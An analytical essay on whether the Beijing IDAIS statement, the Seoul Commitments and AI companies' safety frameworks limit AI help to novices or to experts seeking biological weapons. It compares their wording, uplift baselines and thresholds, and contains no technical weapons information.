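# Whether international AI red-line statements prohibit helping novices or helping experts to make biological weapons

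## Novice uplift, expert uplift and the three statements

An AI red line is a limit on the behaviour or use of AI that its proponents want nobody ever to cross. Since 2024 several international texts have proposed such limits or committed companies to something close to them, and help with weapons of mass destruction is a common candidate. Three texts recur in the debate: a statement that Chinese and Western scientists signed in Beijing in March 2024, commitments that AI companies made at the time of a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a public appeal from September 2025 whose organisers cite the other two as precedents.

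An AI system could help someone with a little university biology attempt what specialists can already do, which is usually called novice uplift, or help specialists attempt what nobody has done yet, which is called expert uplift. A rule against one does not necessarily prohibit the other. Anthropic and OpenAI, two of the leading AI developers, set a separate threshold for each in their safety frameworks, the documents in which companies describe the severe risks they watch for and how they plan to respond. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) reproduces the two companies' wording side by side. Whether the three international statements make the same distinction depends first on what uplift means.

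### Uplift as a comparison

Uplift is the increase in a person's or group's ability to do something harmful when they have an AI system, compared with the same people without it. What the same people could do without the system is the baseline. A model that recites a textbook gives no uplift to a reader who owns the textbook, however alarming the recital looks on screen. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, build the baseline into their definition: they count only the gain that a non-specialist owes to the model, over and above public tools. (CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.)

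Whether a model provides uplift can depend on the baseline. Gupta and colleagues gave their comparison group the internet and a traditional search engine. OpenAI's framework, as quoted by Anterola and colleagues, uses the tools available in 2021. With a fixed date, the measured gain grows with every generation of models. If the baseline instead includes rival models already available to the public, each new release may add very little, even when the total gain since 2021 is large. A text that prohibits uplift without naming a baseline leaves readers to choose one.

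Researchers measure uplift with controlled trials. In the simplest design, which *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes from a company's framework, researchers compare a group that has access to the model with one that does not. Gupta and colleagues used three groups over two days. The first planned an attack on paper without the model, then revised the plan with the model's help the next day. The second planned only without the model, and the third had it from the start. Specialists who did not know which group had written each plan graded the results. The researchers could therefore estimate separately how much a model helps someone write a plan from scratch and how much it helps someone improve an existing plan.

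*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) reserves the phrase "real uplift risk" for gains in hands-on laboratory work, because there is a large gap between describing a biological threat and making one, especially for people without relevant expertise. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) reports a randomised trial of novices on hands-on laboratory tasks.

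*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) compares how four organisations use the word "uplift" and finds four different usages. The research institute RAND applies it to any gain in human performance from access to AI. The UK's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and real-world harm. Anthropic uses it for CBRN risks without a methodological definition. OpenAI rarely used the word, and when it did, it meant improvement from one model version to the next. Negotiators who wrote "uplift" into a treaty would therefore bring this disagreement about its meaning into the treaty.

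### Why "substantially" does not settle the matter

Suppose that AI raises a novice's chance of making a biological weapon from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, and an expert's from 20% to 30%. These numbers are invented.

| | Without AI | With AI | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 0.1% | 1% | 10 | 0.9 percentage points |
| Expert | 20% | 30% | 1.5 | 10 percentage points |

The novice gains far more in relative terms, improving tenfold while the expert improves 1.5-fold, but the expert's absolute gain is about eleven times the novice's. Both calculations are correct, and words such as "substantially" or "significantly" do not specify which one applies.

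This problem is well known in medical statistics. *Methods in causal inference. Part 2* gives an example in which a treatment moves one group's outcome from 5 to 10 and another's from 15 to 20. Both groups gain 5 in absolute terms, but in relative terms the first group's outcome doubles while the second's rises by only a third. Whether a treatment's effect differs between groups, and by how much, depends mathematically on the scale used, according to *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data*.

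The scale can exclude one kind of user altogether. An expert who starts at 20% can improve at most fivefold, because no chance exceeds 100%. A rule against a tenfold gain would therefore never apply to that expert, even if it referred to "any person". A rule against a gain of ten percentage points would not apply to the novice until the novice's chance had passed 10%, a hundredfold rise.

Why not simply ask which gain does more damage? That requires two more quantities. Anterola and colleagues express the expected harm from a given kind of attack as

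E[H] = N × P × h

where N is the number of attempts in a year, P the chance that an attempt succeeds and h the harm from a success. In the invented example, 1,000 novice attempts would yield nine additional successes and ten expert attempts would yield one. At equal harm per success, novice attempts must outnumber expert attempts by about eleven to one before the novices' gain matters more. If each expert success did ten times the harm, the ten expert attempts would again come out slightly ahead. Nobody has good figures for these quantities. Anterola and colleagues themselves assign no values to N or h for biology, and they conclude that the evidence is too thin to support a numerical threshold.

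Their treatment of P explains how a novice's chance of success can rise tenfold and stay low. An attacker must get through every stage of an attack, so the overall chance is the product of the chances at each stage. If there are three stages, each with a 1 in 10 chance, the overall chance is 1 in 1,000. If an AI system made success at one stage certain, the overall chance would rise to 1 in 100, and 99 out of 100 novices would still fail. Anterola and colleagues warn that this method gives too low a figure if it counts only one route through a stage where the attacker can choose among several. People who worry about the tenfold rise and people who are reassured by the 99% failure rate may agree on every fact.

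### Who is helped, and what they make

Discussions of novice and expert uplift tend to conflate who the user is with what the user is making. The user may be a novice, a trained group or a state programme. The product may be a known agent, meaning a pathogen or toxin that already exists or is documented, or a novel agent, meaning one that is newly designed or substantially changed.

The *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* from the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a security non-profit, combines novice and expert uplift. It contrasts easier access to knowledge and troubleshooting for malicious actors with a higher ceiling on the harm that biology can do. Easier access suggests novices and known agents, while a higher ceiling suggests experts and novel agents. Anterola and colleagues distinguish more carefully between four levels of user: a novice with basic scientific education, a semi-skilled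 person at about master's level, an expert team with doctorates and a laboratory, and a state programme. They match a novice working with a known agent to the lower thresholds of Anthropic and OpenAI, and an expert team working with an enhanced or novel agent to the upper ones, with state programmes beyond both.

This scheme omits two possible combinations. An expert team might use AI to make a known agent faster or more reliably, which is one way to read the rise from 20% to 30%. A novice might obtain a novel agent if the AI system designed it. The word "novel" is therefore fairly good evidence, but not proof, that a text was written with experts in mind.

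The definition of "novice" also varies. For biology, Gupta and colleagues' trial required at least one college-level course in a relevant life science and excluded anyone who had completed a degree in the field. Anthropic's lower threshold refers to people with basic technical backgrounds, which Anterola and colleagues explain using the company's phrase "undergraduate STEM degrees". A recent biology graduate would therefore be excluded from the trial but fall within Anthropic's threshold. Google DeepMind describes actors by their resources, "low to medium", rather than their training, which could include a trained biologist with little money.

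### The three statements

The Beijing statement was produced on 10 and 11 March 2024 at the second session of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, the Safe AI Forum hosted the session with the Beijing Academy of AI, and the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials on the second day. The newsletter AI Safety in China counts 24 signatories, including the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) contains a "non-exhaustive" list of five red lines, and the one on weapons uses the word "substantially". Most of its requests are addressed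 to governments, such as a register of large models and training runs, but it puts the burden of proof on developers. The statement is not binding, and the newsletter notes that the signatures of Zhang Peng of Zhipu AI and Li Hang of ByteDance committed their companies to no concrete measure. Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026) describes a fifth session, whose declaration also covers biological misuse.

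On 21 May 2024 the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen organisations, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Zhipu, had agreed to the Seoul Commitments, a set of voluntary promises (UK and Republic of Korea governments, *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024). MLex (2025) reported that Nvidia, Magic, MiniMax and 01.ai joined in February 2025. Each signatory promises to publish a safety framework and to set its own thresholds for intolerable risk. By December 2025, twelve companies had published a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), from the evaluation organisation METR. The commitments have no legal force, but Anterola and colleagues point out that the European Union's AI Act and a Californian statute, SB-53, increasingly require such frameworks, so a company that abandoned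 its commitment might still have to produce one.

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* appeared in September 2025, during the 80th session of the United Nations General Assembly. Two non-profits, the French Center for AI Safety (CeSIA) and The Future Society, manage it. One of the researchers behind *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* works at CeSIA. The Call's website lists more than 300 prominent individuals and more than 90 organisations as supporters. Hinton, Bengio and Yao are again among them, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed in a personal capacity. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, signed as an organisation, so the company has a link to all three texts. The Call asks governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026. It is a petition and creates no obligations. Its examples of possible red lines appear in a separate FAQ, where the campaign notes that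 it endorses none of them in particular.

None of the three statements is a law or a treaty. Their wording still matters because people who draft binding rules often start from existing texts, and the Call's organisers invite states to turn the Seoul promises into shared thresholds.

### Reading a text for its tier

The tier of a rule on uplift is the level of user at which it begins to apply. Five elements of a text can indicate the tier: the user, the activity (design, production, acquisition or use), the agent, the size of the increase, and what must happen when a system reaches the limit. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that an experiment must specify the actors, the baseline, the scope of the attack, the scoring and the decision rule for its result to be interpretable. Here the baseline is grouped with the size of the increase, since neither means much without the other.

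A red line can specify novice uplift unambiguously, as in this invented example: "No company may release an AI system that makes a person without a science degree ten times as likely to produce a known biological weapon as the same person would be with a search engine." Another invented example specifies expert uplift: "A developer must stop work on any AI system that adds ten percentage points to a trained research team's chance of designing a biological weapon more dangerous than any yet known, compared with the team's chance using its existing software."

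| Element | Novice sentence | Expert sentence |
|---|---|---|
| User | A person without a science degree | A trained research team |
| Activity | Production | Design |
| Agent | Known | More dangerous than any yet known |
| Size of increase | Tenfold, against a search engine | Ten percentage points, against existing software |
| What must follow | No release | The developer stops work |

The elements differ in strength as evidence. The named user is the most direct, but the size of the increase can override it. If the novice sentence named "a trained research team" and were otherwise unchanged, the size of the increase would keep it from ever applying to a team that starts at 20%. The activity and the agent support an inference, since design usually requires training and a known agent suggests a user who could not have succeeded alone. The required response is the weakest clue. A complete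 halt might suggest a rarer and graver capability than a call for extra safeguards would, but a cautious drafter could also demand a halt at the novice tier.

A text points to novices or to experts if it names that group, or if its other elements fit that group and fit the other badly. It covers both if it applies to users whatever their training and measures the increase in their ability in a way that can detect a gain at either level, for instance with a separate limit for each.

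Finally, a text may leave the tier undefined. This verdict is hard to separate from the previous one when the text uses a general noun such as "people" or "actors". Such a noun ordinarily includes both experts and novices, and a drafter who wanted an exception would have written one. But the noun determines only whose gain counts, not how large the gain must be, and the invented figures show that the same model can appear to help novices a lot and experts a little, or the reverse. A text with a general noun and no usable measure therefore leaves the tier undefined, even though its wording covers every user.

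## The Beijing statement: helping "actors" to "design" weapons

In their only sentence on weapons, the scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 ruled out any AI system that would "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". After a comma, the sentence goes on: "or violate the biological or chemical weapons convention". The sentence mentions neither novices nor experts, and the rest of the IDAIS statement does not define "actors", "design" or "substantially". Any claim about which group the sentence covers therefore rests on its wording, the neighbouring red lines and what the same people wrote later.

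### The five elements

The Beijing statement uses the word "actors" without qualification. A chemistry student, a terrorist cell, a vaccine company and a defence ministry are all actors, so in its ordinary meaning the word includes people at every level of training. At the first dialogue, near Oxford in October 2023, the scientists had warned of "malicious or careless actors", which describes attitudes rather than skills.

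The sentence mentions only the design of weapons, not obtaining, making or using a biological agent. Read strictly, it does not apply to a system that helps a novice grow a pathogen from an existing protocol.

"Weapons of mass destruction" does not separate known agents from novel ones. Neither does "design", because a team could design a new weapon around an existing pathogen, even though nobody designs the pathogen itself. One conjecture is that the drafters chose "design" because the phrase also covers nuclear weapons. An AI system can help design a nuclear weapon but cannot supply the uranium or plutonium, so drafters looking for one verb to fit every kind of weapon might have picked "design" without thinking about novices and experts.

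The Beijing statement gives no baseline or scale for "substantially", so the word could refer to either the novice's relative gain or the expert's absolute gain in the previous section's invented example. "Ability" is also ambiguous. It could mean the chance of success or being able to do the task at all. In the second sense, the invented novice, who still fails 99 times out of 100, has arguably not gained the ability.

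The scientists wanted a ban on developing or deploying any system that crosses a red line. To enforce it, governments would make access to global markets conditional on domestic rules that meet a common standard, and an international audit would check those rules. The ban applies to all five red lines, including those on self-replication and deception, so its severity doesn't help determine which users the weapons line concerns.

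### Three readings

The word "design" counts against reading the line as being about novices. A novice mostly needs help following methods that specialists worked out long ago and handling living material in a laboratory, so a drafter with novices in mind would more naturally have written "make" or "acquire". The novice reading has some support from the unqualified noun "actors", which can include novices, and from "substantially". If that word means a large proportional gain, the largest gains usually go to people who start with almost no chance of success.

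The verb "design" supports the expert reading, because designing a weapon ordinarily takes training. So does the opening of the statement, where the scientists warn of "catastrophic or even existential risks" that could grow as AI approaches or surpasses human intelligence. A weapon worse than any in existence fits that warning better than a poor copy of a known one. But a drafter thinking of well-resourced teams or governments could have named them instead of writing "actors". The expert reading also assumes that the person does the designing. If the AI system does it and the person only gives instructions, someone without training could produce a design, and their ability may increase much more than an expert's.

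Four invented cases show how the two key words sort different kinds of help:

| Help from an AI system | Is the user an "actor"? | Is the activity "design"? |
|---|---|---|
| A student gets help growing a known pathogen | Yes | No |
| A student has the system design a new pathogen | Yes | Yes, if instructing the system counts as designing |
| A trained team gets help growing a known pathogen | Yes | No |
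| A trained team gets help designing a new pathogen | Yes | Yes |

The last column depends on what the user is doing and hardly at all on the user's training. Taken literally, then, the sentence distinguishes between activities. It applies to experts more than novices only to the extent that experts do more of the designing, which becomes less true as AI systems take over more of the work.

The third possibility is that the signatories left the tier open. This would explain why they paired a broad noun, "actors", with a narrow verb, "design", a combination more typical of loose drafting than of a deliberate choice. *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* says the text came out of one day's discussion of technical and governance questions about AI in general. IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists mostly computer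 scientists as signatories, with some governance scholars and company executives, and gives none of them a post in biology or chemistry. The signatories also intended to extend the list of red lines at future dialogues. This reading explains less well why they settled on "design" when their own heading for the item was the broader "Assisting Weapon Development".

Under the test in the previous section, the tier is undefined. The word "actors" covers every user, but the sentence doesn't specify how large a gain must be or how to measure it. A system that greatly improved both students' and specialists' ability to design weapons, on any baseline and any scale, would still cross the line under all three readings. The readings differ on systems that help one group much more than the other.

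### What a system can do and what it does to people

The five red lines are worded differently. Three cover what a system can do. No system should "be able to" copy or improve itself without human approval, carry out seriously damaging cyberattacks on its own, or consistently mislead its designers and regulators about the other red lines. The line on power covers a system's conduct, and prohibits systems from "tak[ing] actions" that unduly increase their influence. The weapons line covers how a system changes what people can do.

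This matters for a capable model behind safeguards. Suppose a model knows enough to help design a dangerous pathogen, but its developer has trained it to refuse such requests and added filters that block the answers. As long as these safeguards hold, members of the public can do nothing they could not do before, so the developer has not crossed the weapons line with respect to them. The developer would find it harder to defend a model with a comparable talent for autonomous cyberattacks, because the cyber line forbids the ability itself. The developer could argue that a "system" includes its safeguards and so cannot attack anyone, but the weapons line does not require this extra step.

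The statement's deception line supports the view that knowledge alone does not cross the weapons line. It refers to a system's "capability to cross" a red line, which treats the capability and the crossing as separate things. But the statement also aims to prevent breaches by "developed or deployed systems", and an undeployed system can raise the ability of very few people, namely the developer's staff and anyone who steals a copy. If the drafters expected the weapons line to seriously constrain development, they may have been thinking of the model's capability. The wording of the weapons line itself fits the first view better.

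Safeguards also treat users differently, so the tier affects whether a developer can rely on them. A company may refuse a student's question but answer the same question from a virologist whose identity and employer it has checked. On a novice reading, this arrangement respects the line. On an expert reading, the virologist is an actor whose ability to design a weapon has increased, and the sentence has no exception for good intentions. The statement from the fifth dialogue, held in London in April 2026, recommends limiting the most dangerous biological capabilities to "validated users, such as researchers at vetted institutions". *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026), from Tsinghua University's Institute for AI Industry Research (AIR), prints that statement in Chinese and English. Several people signed both it and the 2024 statement. They presumably never meant to forbid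 help to vetted researchers, but the 2024 sentence does not exempt it.

The London signatories also called current model-level safeguards "fragile and routinely bypassed", particularly for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download and the developer cannot withdraw. For these models, the knowledge they contain differs less from the abilities they give people, so the red line on weapons is close to a limit on capability.

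### The grammar of "or violate"

The second half of the sentence can be read in two ways. It may mean that no system should substantially increase the ability of actors either to design weapons or to violate the conventions. It could also mean that no system should itself violate the conventions. The comma before "or" slightly favours the second reading, but the first makes more sense because the conventions bind the states that join them, and an AI system cannot join a treaty.

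Press reports from the time, in Silicon UK and on the website Today in the Markets, quote the sentence without the "or" before "violate" and go straight on to cyberattacks. Their wording is the same, so they probably share an origin. In that form the sentence reads as a list of things a system should not do: increase actors' ability, violate the conventions, execute attacks. The reporters may have cut the word to make the list read smoothly, or they may have had an earlier draft.

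This choice affects the case for both the novice and expert readings. If the clause is about actors' ability to violate the conventions, the red line covers more than design, since the conventions also prohibit producing and stockpiling weapons. It could then cover helping someone grow a known agent for an attack, and the main objection to the novice reading would be much weaker. If the clause is about the system's own conduct, the red line covers help to people only with design. A strict reader could object to the first interpretation because only a state that has joined a treaty can violate it, which would make governments the relevant "actors". The drafters more likely used "violate" loosely, to mean doing what the conventions forbid.

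### What the organisers and signatories added

In their summary of the red lines, the organisers wrote of systems that "enable building weapons of mass destruction", and the IDAIS website uses the same phrase. Building differs from designing, since a person can build something from another's design. If the organisers regarded the two words as interchangeable, "design" is poor evidence that the drafters had specialists in mind. However, the summary was written for a press release and compresses five red lines into one sentence, so it is weaker evidence than the text that people signed.

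Remarks by two signatories, Bengio and Toby Ord, do not address who the "actors" are. In the organisers' announcement, Bengio called the meeting an extraordinary opportunity to bring Chinese and Western experts together on the safety of artificial general intelligence. In the article on Today in the Markets, he described red lines that "no powerful AI system should cross" and that governments should impose on both development and deployment. Ord, an Oxford researcher, described "remarkable agreement" at the forum, Silicon UK reported. That agreement is compatible with any of the three readings, because signatories can easily agree on a sentence that each of them reads differently.

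IDAIS published the Beijing statement in Chinese as well as English. The Chinese versions of the other IDAIS statements show which words translators have used for the terms at issue:

| English | Chinese | Statement | Literal sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| actors | 参与者 | Oxford, 2023 | participants |
| actors | 行为体 | London, 2026 | entities that act |
| design | 设计 | London, 2026 | design |
| substantial (uplift) | 显著 | London, 2026 | marked, notable |
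| meaningful (uplift) | 实质性 | London, 2026 | substantive |

The Oxford wording comes from Tsinghua AIR's text of the first statement. Neither Chinese word for "actors" implies any level of skill. In the London text, 行为体 covers everyone from a lone individual to a well-resourced organisation. The word for "design" is an ordinary one, and neither adjective specifies a baseline or a scale. If the Beijing translators chose any of these words, the Chinese text is as open as the English.

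Small differences between translations would also be poor evidence. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024), which prints the statement from the third dialogue, uses three Chinese terms for the English "safety case", meaning "argument", "safety example" and "safety report". Versions of the London statement differ in a way that directly affects who counts as a novice. In English the signatories warned of non-state actors "with minimal capacity". The Chinese version has "extremely limited resources", while Tsinghua University's English summary has "minimal technical capacity". A trained biologist with no money would fit the Chinese description but not the university's. That passage concerns cyberattacks, but a treaty on biological weapons in several languages could easily have the same problem.

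### Venice, Shanghai and London

The third dialogue, held in Venice in September 2024, focused on ways to enforce the red lines, according to IT-Online. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2024) proposed that developers demonstrate to their national authorities that their systems will not cross red lines "such as those defined in" the Beijing statement. It also proposed early-warning thresholds, levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a line. A model below the threshold would need only limited testing. For a model above it, the developer would have to submit a safety case, a quantitative argument strong enough to convince the scientific community, and governments could require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment.

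This mechanism needs to distinguish novices from experts more urgently than the Beijing sentence did. A threshold for novices might depend on how well a model explains and corrects standard laboratory work, and a threshold for experts on whether it can contribute something that specialists do not already know. The same model could exceed one threshold and remain far below the other. The Venice signatories set neither threshold. They described the Beijing red lines as "defined" and, in the next sentence, called for further scientific consensus on risks and red lines. Futurism complained at the time that the statement was "relatively vague on what these exact risks are".

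The fourth dialogue, in Shanghai in July 2025, was mainly about deception by AI systems. Its participants called for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" and for an international body to coordinate standards and verification. These lines concern actions that AI must never take. The summary on IDAIS's website does not mention help with weapons, which does not fit that description neatly because it depends on what a person goes on to do.

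The London statement, produced by the same series two years after Beijing, came closest to an answer. Its signatories wrote that AI strengthens malicious non-state actors in two ways: more people become able to do harm, and the worst they can do becomes more severe. On biology, they recommended that leading AI countries learn to test frontier systems for meaningful uplift "for both experts and non-experts".

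The London statement is some evidence of what "actors" meant in 2024, since Bengio, Yao, Russell and Zhang signed both statements. It also undermines the expert reading's assumption that anyone designing a weapon must be a specialist. Its signatories observed that frontier systems outperform experts with doctorates on tasks relevant to pathogen design, and that this puts "lower-level biological capabilities within reach of non-experts". They expected AI soon to give dangerous capabilities, possibly including the design of pathogens worse than any in nature, to "actors who cannot access them today". Here the actors who might gain the ability to design pathogens are people who currently lack the means, and they need not be specialists.

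But people can change their minds in two years, and AI changed a good deal in that time. The London text is also a different kind of document. Its signatories recommended that governments measure uplift for both groups, but they did not say that uplift to either is forbidden, and they did not revise the Beijing sentence. It is fair to conclude that several of the Beijing statement's authors now take both kinds of uplift seriously. That makes it harder to defend reading the sentence as covering only one group, but it does not provide the missing measure.

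The London statement also defines non-state actors, but the definition differs between English and Chinese. The English footnote covers any person or body outside government, including criminal gangs, that both intends to misuse AI and is able to. The Chinese footnote covers any individual or organised group acting without a government's authorisation, with ideological, financial or other motives. A private contractor working on a state's orders falls outside the Chinese definition but could fall within the English one. Neither footnote mentions scientific training. If the definition applied to the Beijing statement, it would exclude governments from "actors" but would not settle whether the term means novices or experts.

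### Turning the line into a test

The Beijing scientists knew that their red lines could not yet be used as tests. They called for methods to "operationalize" them before there was "a meaningful risk of them being crossed", and suggested investment in automated evaluation under human oversight and in red teaming, in which testers try to draw harmful behaviour out of a system. The timing matters because a developer whose model is already near a line has an interest in where others draw it. Two months later, at the Seoul summit, Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, still listed "defining concrete red lines" as the first task for the international community and offered the Beijing dialogue as inspiration.

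Testing whether a system crosses the weapons line would require deciding whose ability to measure, what those people could do without the system, which task should represent designing a weapon, and how large a gain is too large. The tools the scientists listed suit this line less well than the other red lines. An automated test can measure a model's knowledge, but measuring uplift requires a trial with human participants. The scientists also suggested that developers could offer quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs that a system will not cross a line. One can imagine a proof that a program cannot copy itself out of a given computing environment, but it is much harder to imagine a proof about what an unknown person might achieve after a conversation with the program.

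Leaving the tier unsettled also weakens the burden of proof that the scientists placed on developers. A company could test its model on novices, find a small gain and declare that it has not crossed the line, because the Beijing text does not require it to test specialists as well. Another company could test only experts, and both could claim to comply. A cautious regulator might insist on trials with both groups because "actors" includes both, but it would then have to decide what counts as a substantial gain for each.

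IDAIS has not made these choices for weapons. By London, the signatories no longer described the risk as hypothetical. They cited controlled studies in which AI gave substantial uplift in writing virology protocols over internet access alone, and said that by mid-2025 AI systems could help non-experts with some steps of laboratory work. They also said that genome language models, which learn from DNA sequences as chatbots learn from text, had already generated new viable organisms. If the line covers only design, the signatories may still have been in time, since they expected the design of pathogens worse than natural ones in the near future. If it covers more than design, they were already describing the kind of help it was supposed to address, and there was still no agreed way to tell how much help was too much.

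For cyberattacks, the London signatories asked governments and developers to agree on capability thresholds that would trigger testing and delay a model's release, and to write those thresholds into a legal compact. For biology, they asked for the capacity to evaluate uplift and for tiered oversight modelled on biosafety levels, the graded containment rules for laboratories that handle pathogens. They did not ask for agreed thresholds for biology.

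## The Seoul Commitments: thresholds that each company sets

The scientists in Beijing wanted governments to enforce shared red lines. Two months later, at the Seoul summit, sixteen AI companies and research organisations promised to set their own limits. The text they accepted, which the UK and Republic of Korea governments announced, does not mention biological or any other weapons. The signatories promise to manage "severe risks", and each decides for itself which risks are severe, when they become intolerable and whose abilities matter. The governments' own statement the next day did mention biological and chemical weapons, as the UK government reported. Whether the Commitments cover help to novices or help to experts depends on what each company later wrote.

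### What the signatories promised

In paragraph II of the Seoul Commitments, each signatory promises to set thresholds at which severe risks from a model would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated". A signatory can therefore have a model with a dangerous capability and still keep the promise, as long as its safeguards hold. The Beijing scientists left this point unclear. The signatory must also check whether its models have breached the thresholds and how close they are to doing so. It should explain how it chose the thresholds and give specific examples of situations in which a model would pose an intolerable risk. It should take advice from trusted outsiders, including its home government where appropriate, and align the thresholds with international agreements that its government has joined. Those agreements include the weapons conventions, and the Commitments refer to weapons no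 more directly than this.

Under Paragraph III, each signatory explains how it will keep risks within its thresholds, for instance by changing how a model behaves or by protecting the model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft. Under Paragraph IV, if a model meets or exceeds a threshold, the company may continue developing and deploying it only if the company itself judges that the remaining risk would stay below the threshold. "In the extreme", if no safeguard can achieve that, it will not develop or deploy the model at all. Anthropic, which published a policy of this kind in 2023, describes the structure as "if-then", meaning that if a model has a certain capability, the company must introduce stricter safeguards.

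The Commitments supply only one of the five elements that can reveal a text's tier, the required response. They specify no user, activity or agent, and "severe" gives only a rough idea of size. The definitions at the end let a company base its thresholds on a model's capabilities, estimates of risk, the safeguards in place, the setting in which people use the model, or other relevant factors. The only general condition is that it should be possible to assess whether a model has breached a threshold. The list of good practices includes red teaming for "severe and novel threats", but that phrase covers threats of every kind and doesn't suggest that the drafters had novel pathogens in mind.

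Suppose Company A sets its threshold at helping a person without a science degree grow a known pathogen, and Company B sets its threshold at helping virologists design a new one. Each company could release a model that crosses only the other's threshold and still keep its promise.

### What the companies wrote

The signatories were supposed to publish their frameworks by the next summit, in France in February 2025. Of the twenty organisations that had joined by then, eight were still missing from METR's count of published frameworks in December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that IBM had only summarised its existing practices and that Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on devices. It lists the other six as having published nothing: the Chinese companies Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, France's Mistral, the American company Inflection, and the Technology Innovation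 Institute in Abu Dhabi. Because the Commitments leave thresholds to each company, they set no tier for these signatories.

According to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, Cohere, NVIDIA and the South Korean company Naver also published frameworks without setting capability thresholds. Naver gives biochemical weaponisation as an example of misuse. The remaining nine companies did set capability thresholds, and the wording of seven companies' biological thresholds appears below. Anthropic's comes from its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version in force since 8 July 2026, and OpenAI's from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025). The other five are as METR quoted them in December 2025.

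| Company and level | User | Activity and agent | Baseline | Tier | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, non-novel weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Make or obtain, and deploy, a weapon that could cause a catastrophe | None stated | Novice | Maintain or improve current protections |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | Well-resourced team | Design and deploy a new agent | Best AI models of 2023 | Expert | Extend protections of at least that strength to more uses |
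| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant background | Create a known threat | Tools of 2021 | Novice | Safeguards before release, and protection against theft |
| OpenAI, Critical | Expert, or no skilled user if the model does the work | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat, or make a regulated or novel one without human intervention | None stated | Expert, or any user | Halt development until OpenAI has specified safeguards |
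| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | Actors with low to medium resources | Cause extra expected harm at severe scale, agent unspecified | No generative AI | Set by resources | Mitigations |
| Magic | Non-expert, or expert | Non-expert: make a viable pandemic agent. Expert: make a novel threat | None stated | Both | Strong mitigations |
| Meta, outcome 1 | Small cells of low or moderate skill | Make known medium-impact weapons | What the model "uniquely" enables | Novice | Stop development if Meta cannot mitigate a critical risk |
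| Meta, outcomes 2 and 3 | Highly skilled, well-resourced groups | Produce a high-impact agent, strengthen a weaker one, or develop a novel one faster | As above | Expert | As above |
| G42 | Person with introductory biology, or unspecified | Person with introductory biology: develop a weapon. Unspecified user: design a far more damaging novel one | None stated | Novice, then undefined | Enhanced safeguards |
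| Microsoft, High | STEM-educated actor, or expert with a doctorate | STEM-educated actor: known threat. Expert: novel threat | Public information, at the lowest level | Both | Mitigations and a decision on release |
| Microsoft, Critical | Low-skilled actor, or expert | Low-skilled actor: known threat. Expert: highly dangerous novel threat | As above | Both | As above |

Five of the seven companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Magic, Meta and Microsoft) have thresholds for both novices and experts. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, has a threshold that covers a person with only introductory biology and also the design of novel weapons, but it doesn't specify who would design them. Under the test applied to the Beijing sentence, the activity and the agent suggest that experts are meant but do not prove it. Google DeepMind's threshold depends on resources, so it excludes a well-resourced team whatever its training.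 None of the seven companies has a threshold that covers only novices or only experts.

Amazon and xAI are the other two companies with capability thresholds. Amazon promises appropriate safeguards once a model crosses its threshold for the proliferation of CBRN weapons. xAI relies more than most on benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI models. According to the March 2025 edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, xAI proposed in its draft framework to measure both a model's dual-use capability and its resistance to helping with weapons of mass destruction. Benchmark scores describe the model rather than its user, so a threshold based on them doesn't specify the user's skill level unless the company explains whose abilities the scores represent.

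So most companies that answered the question broadly agree that both kinds of uplift matter. They agree much less about everything else in the table, including the baseline for measuring uplift. OpenAI measures uplift to novices against the tools available in 2021, which is close to Google DeepMind's baseline of a world without generative AI. Anthropic measures its upper threshold against a world in which the best AI models are those of 2023, so help that a 2023 chatbot could give does not count.

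Google DeepMind's threshold, unlike the others, depends on the number of people who try. It concerns additional expected harm, which rises with the number of attempts in Anterola and colleagues' formula. For the invented novices described earlier, the model adds nine successes a year if they make 1,000 attempts, and about one every eleven years if they make ten. A threshold defined by what the model enables a person to do would give the same result in both cases, but Google DeepMind could reach opposite results, depending on a guess about how many people would try.

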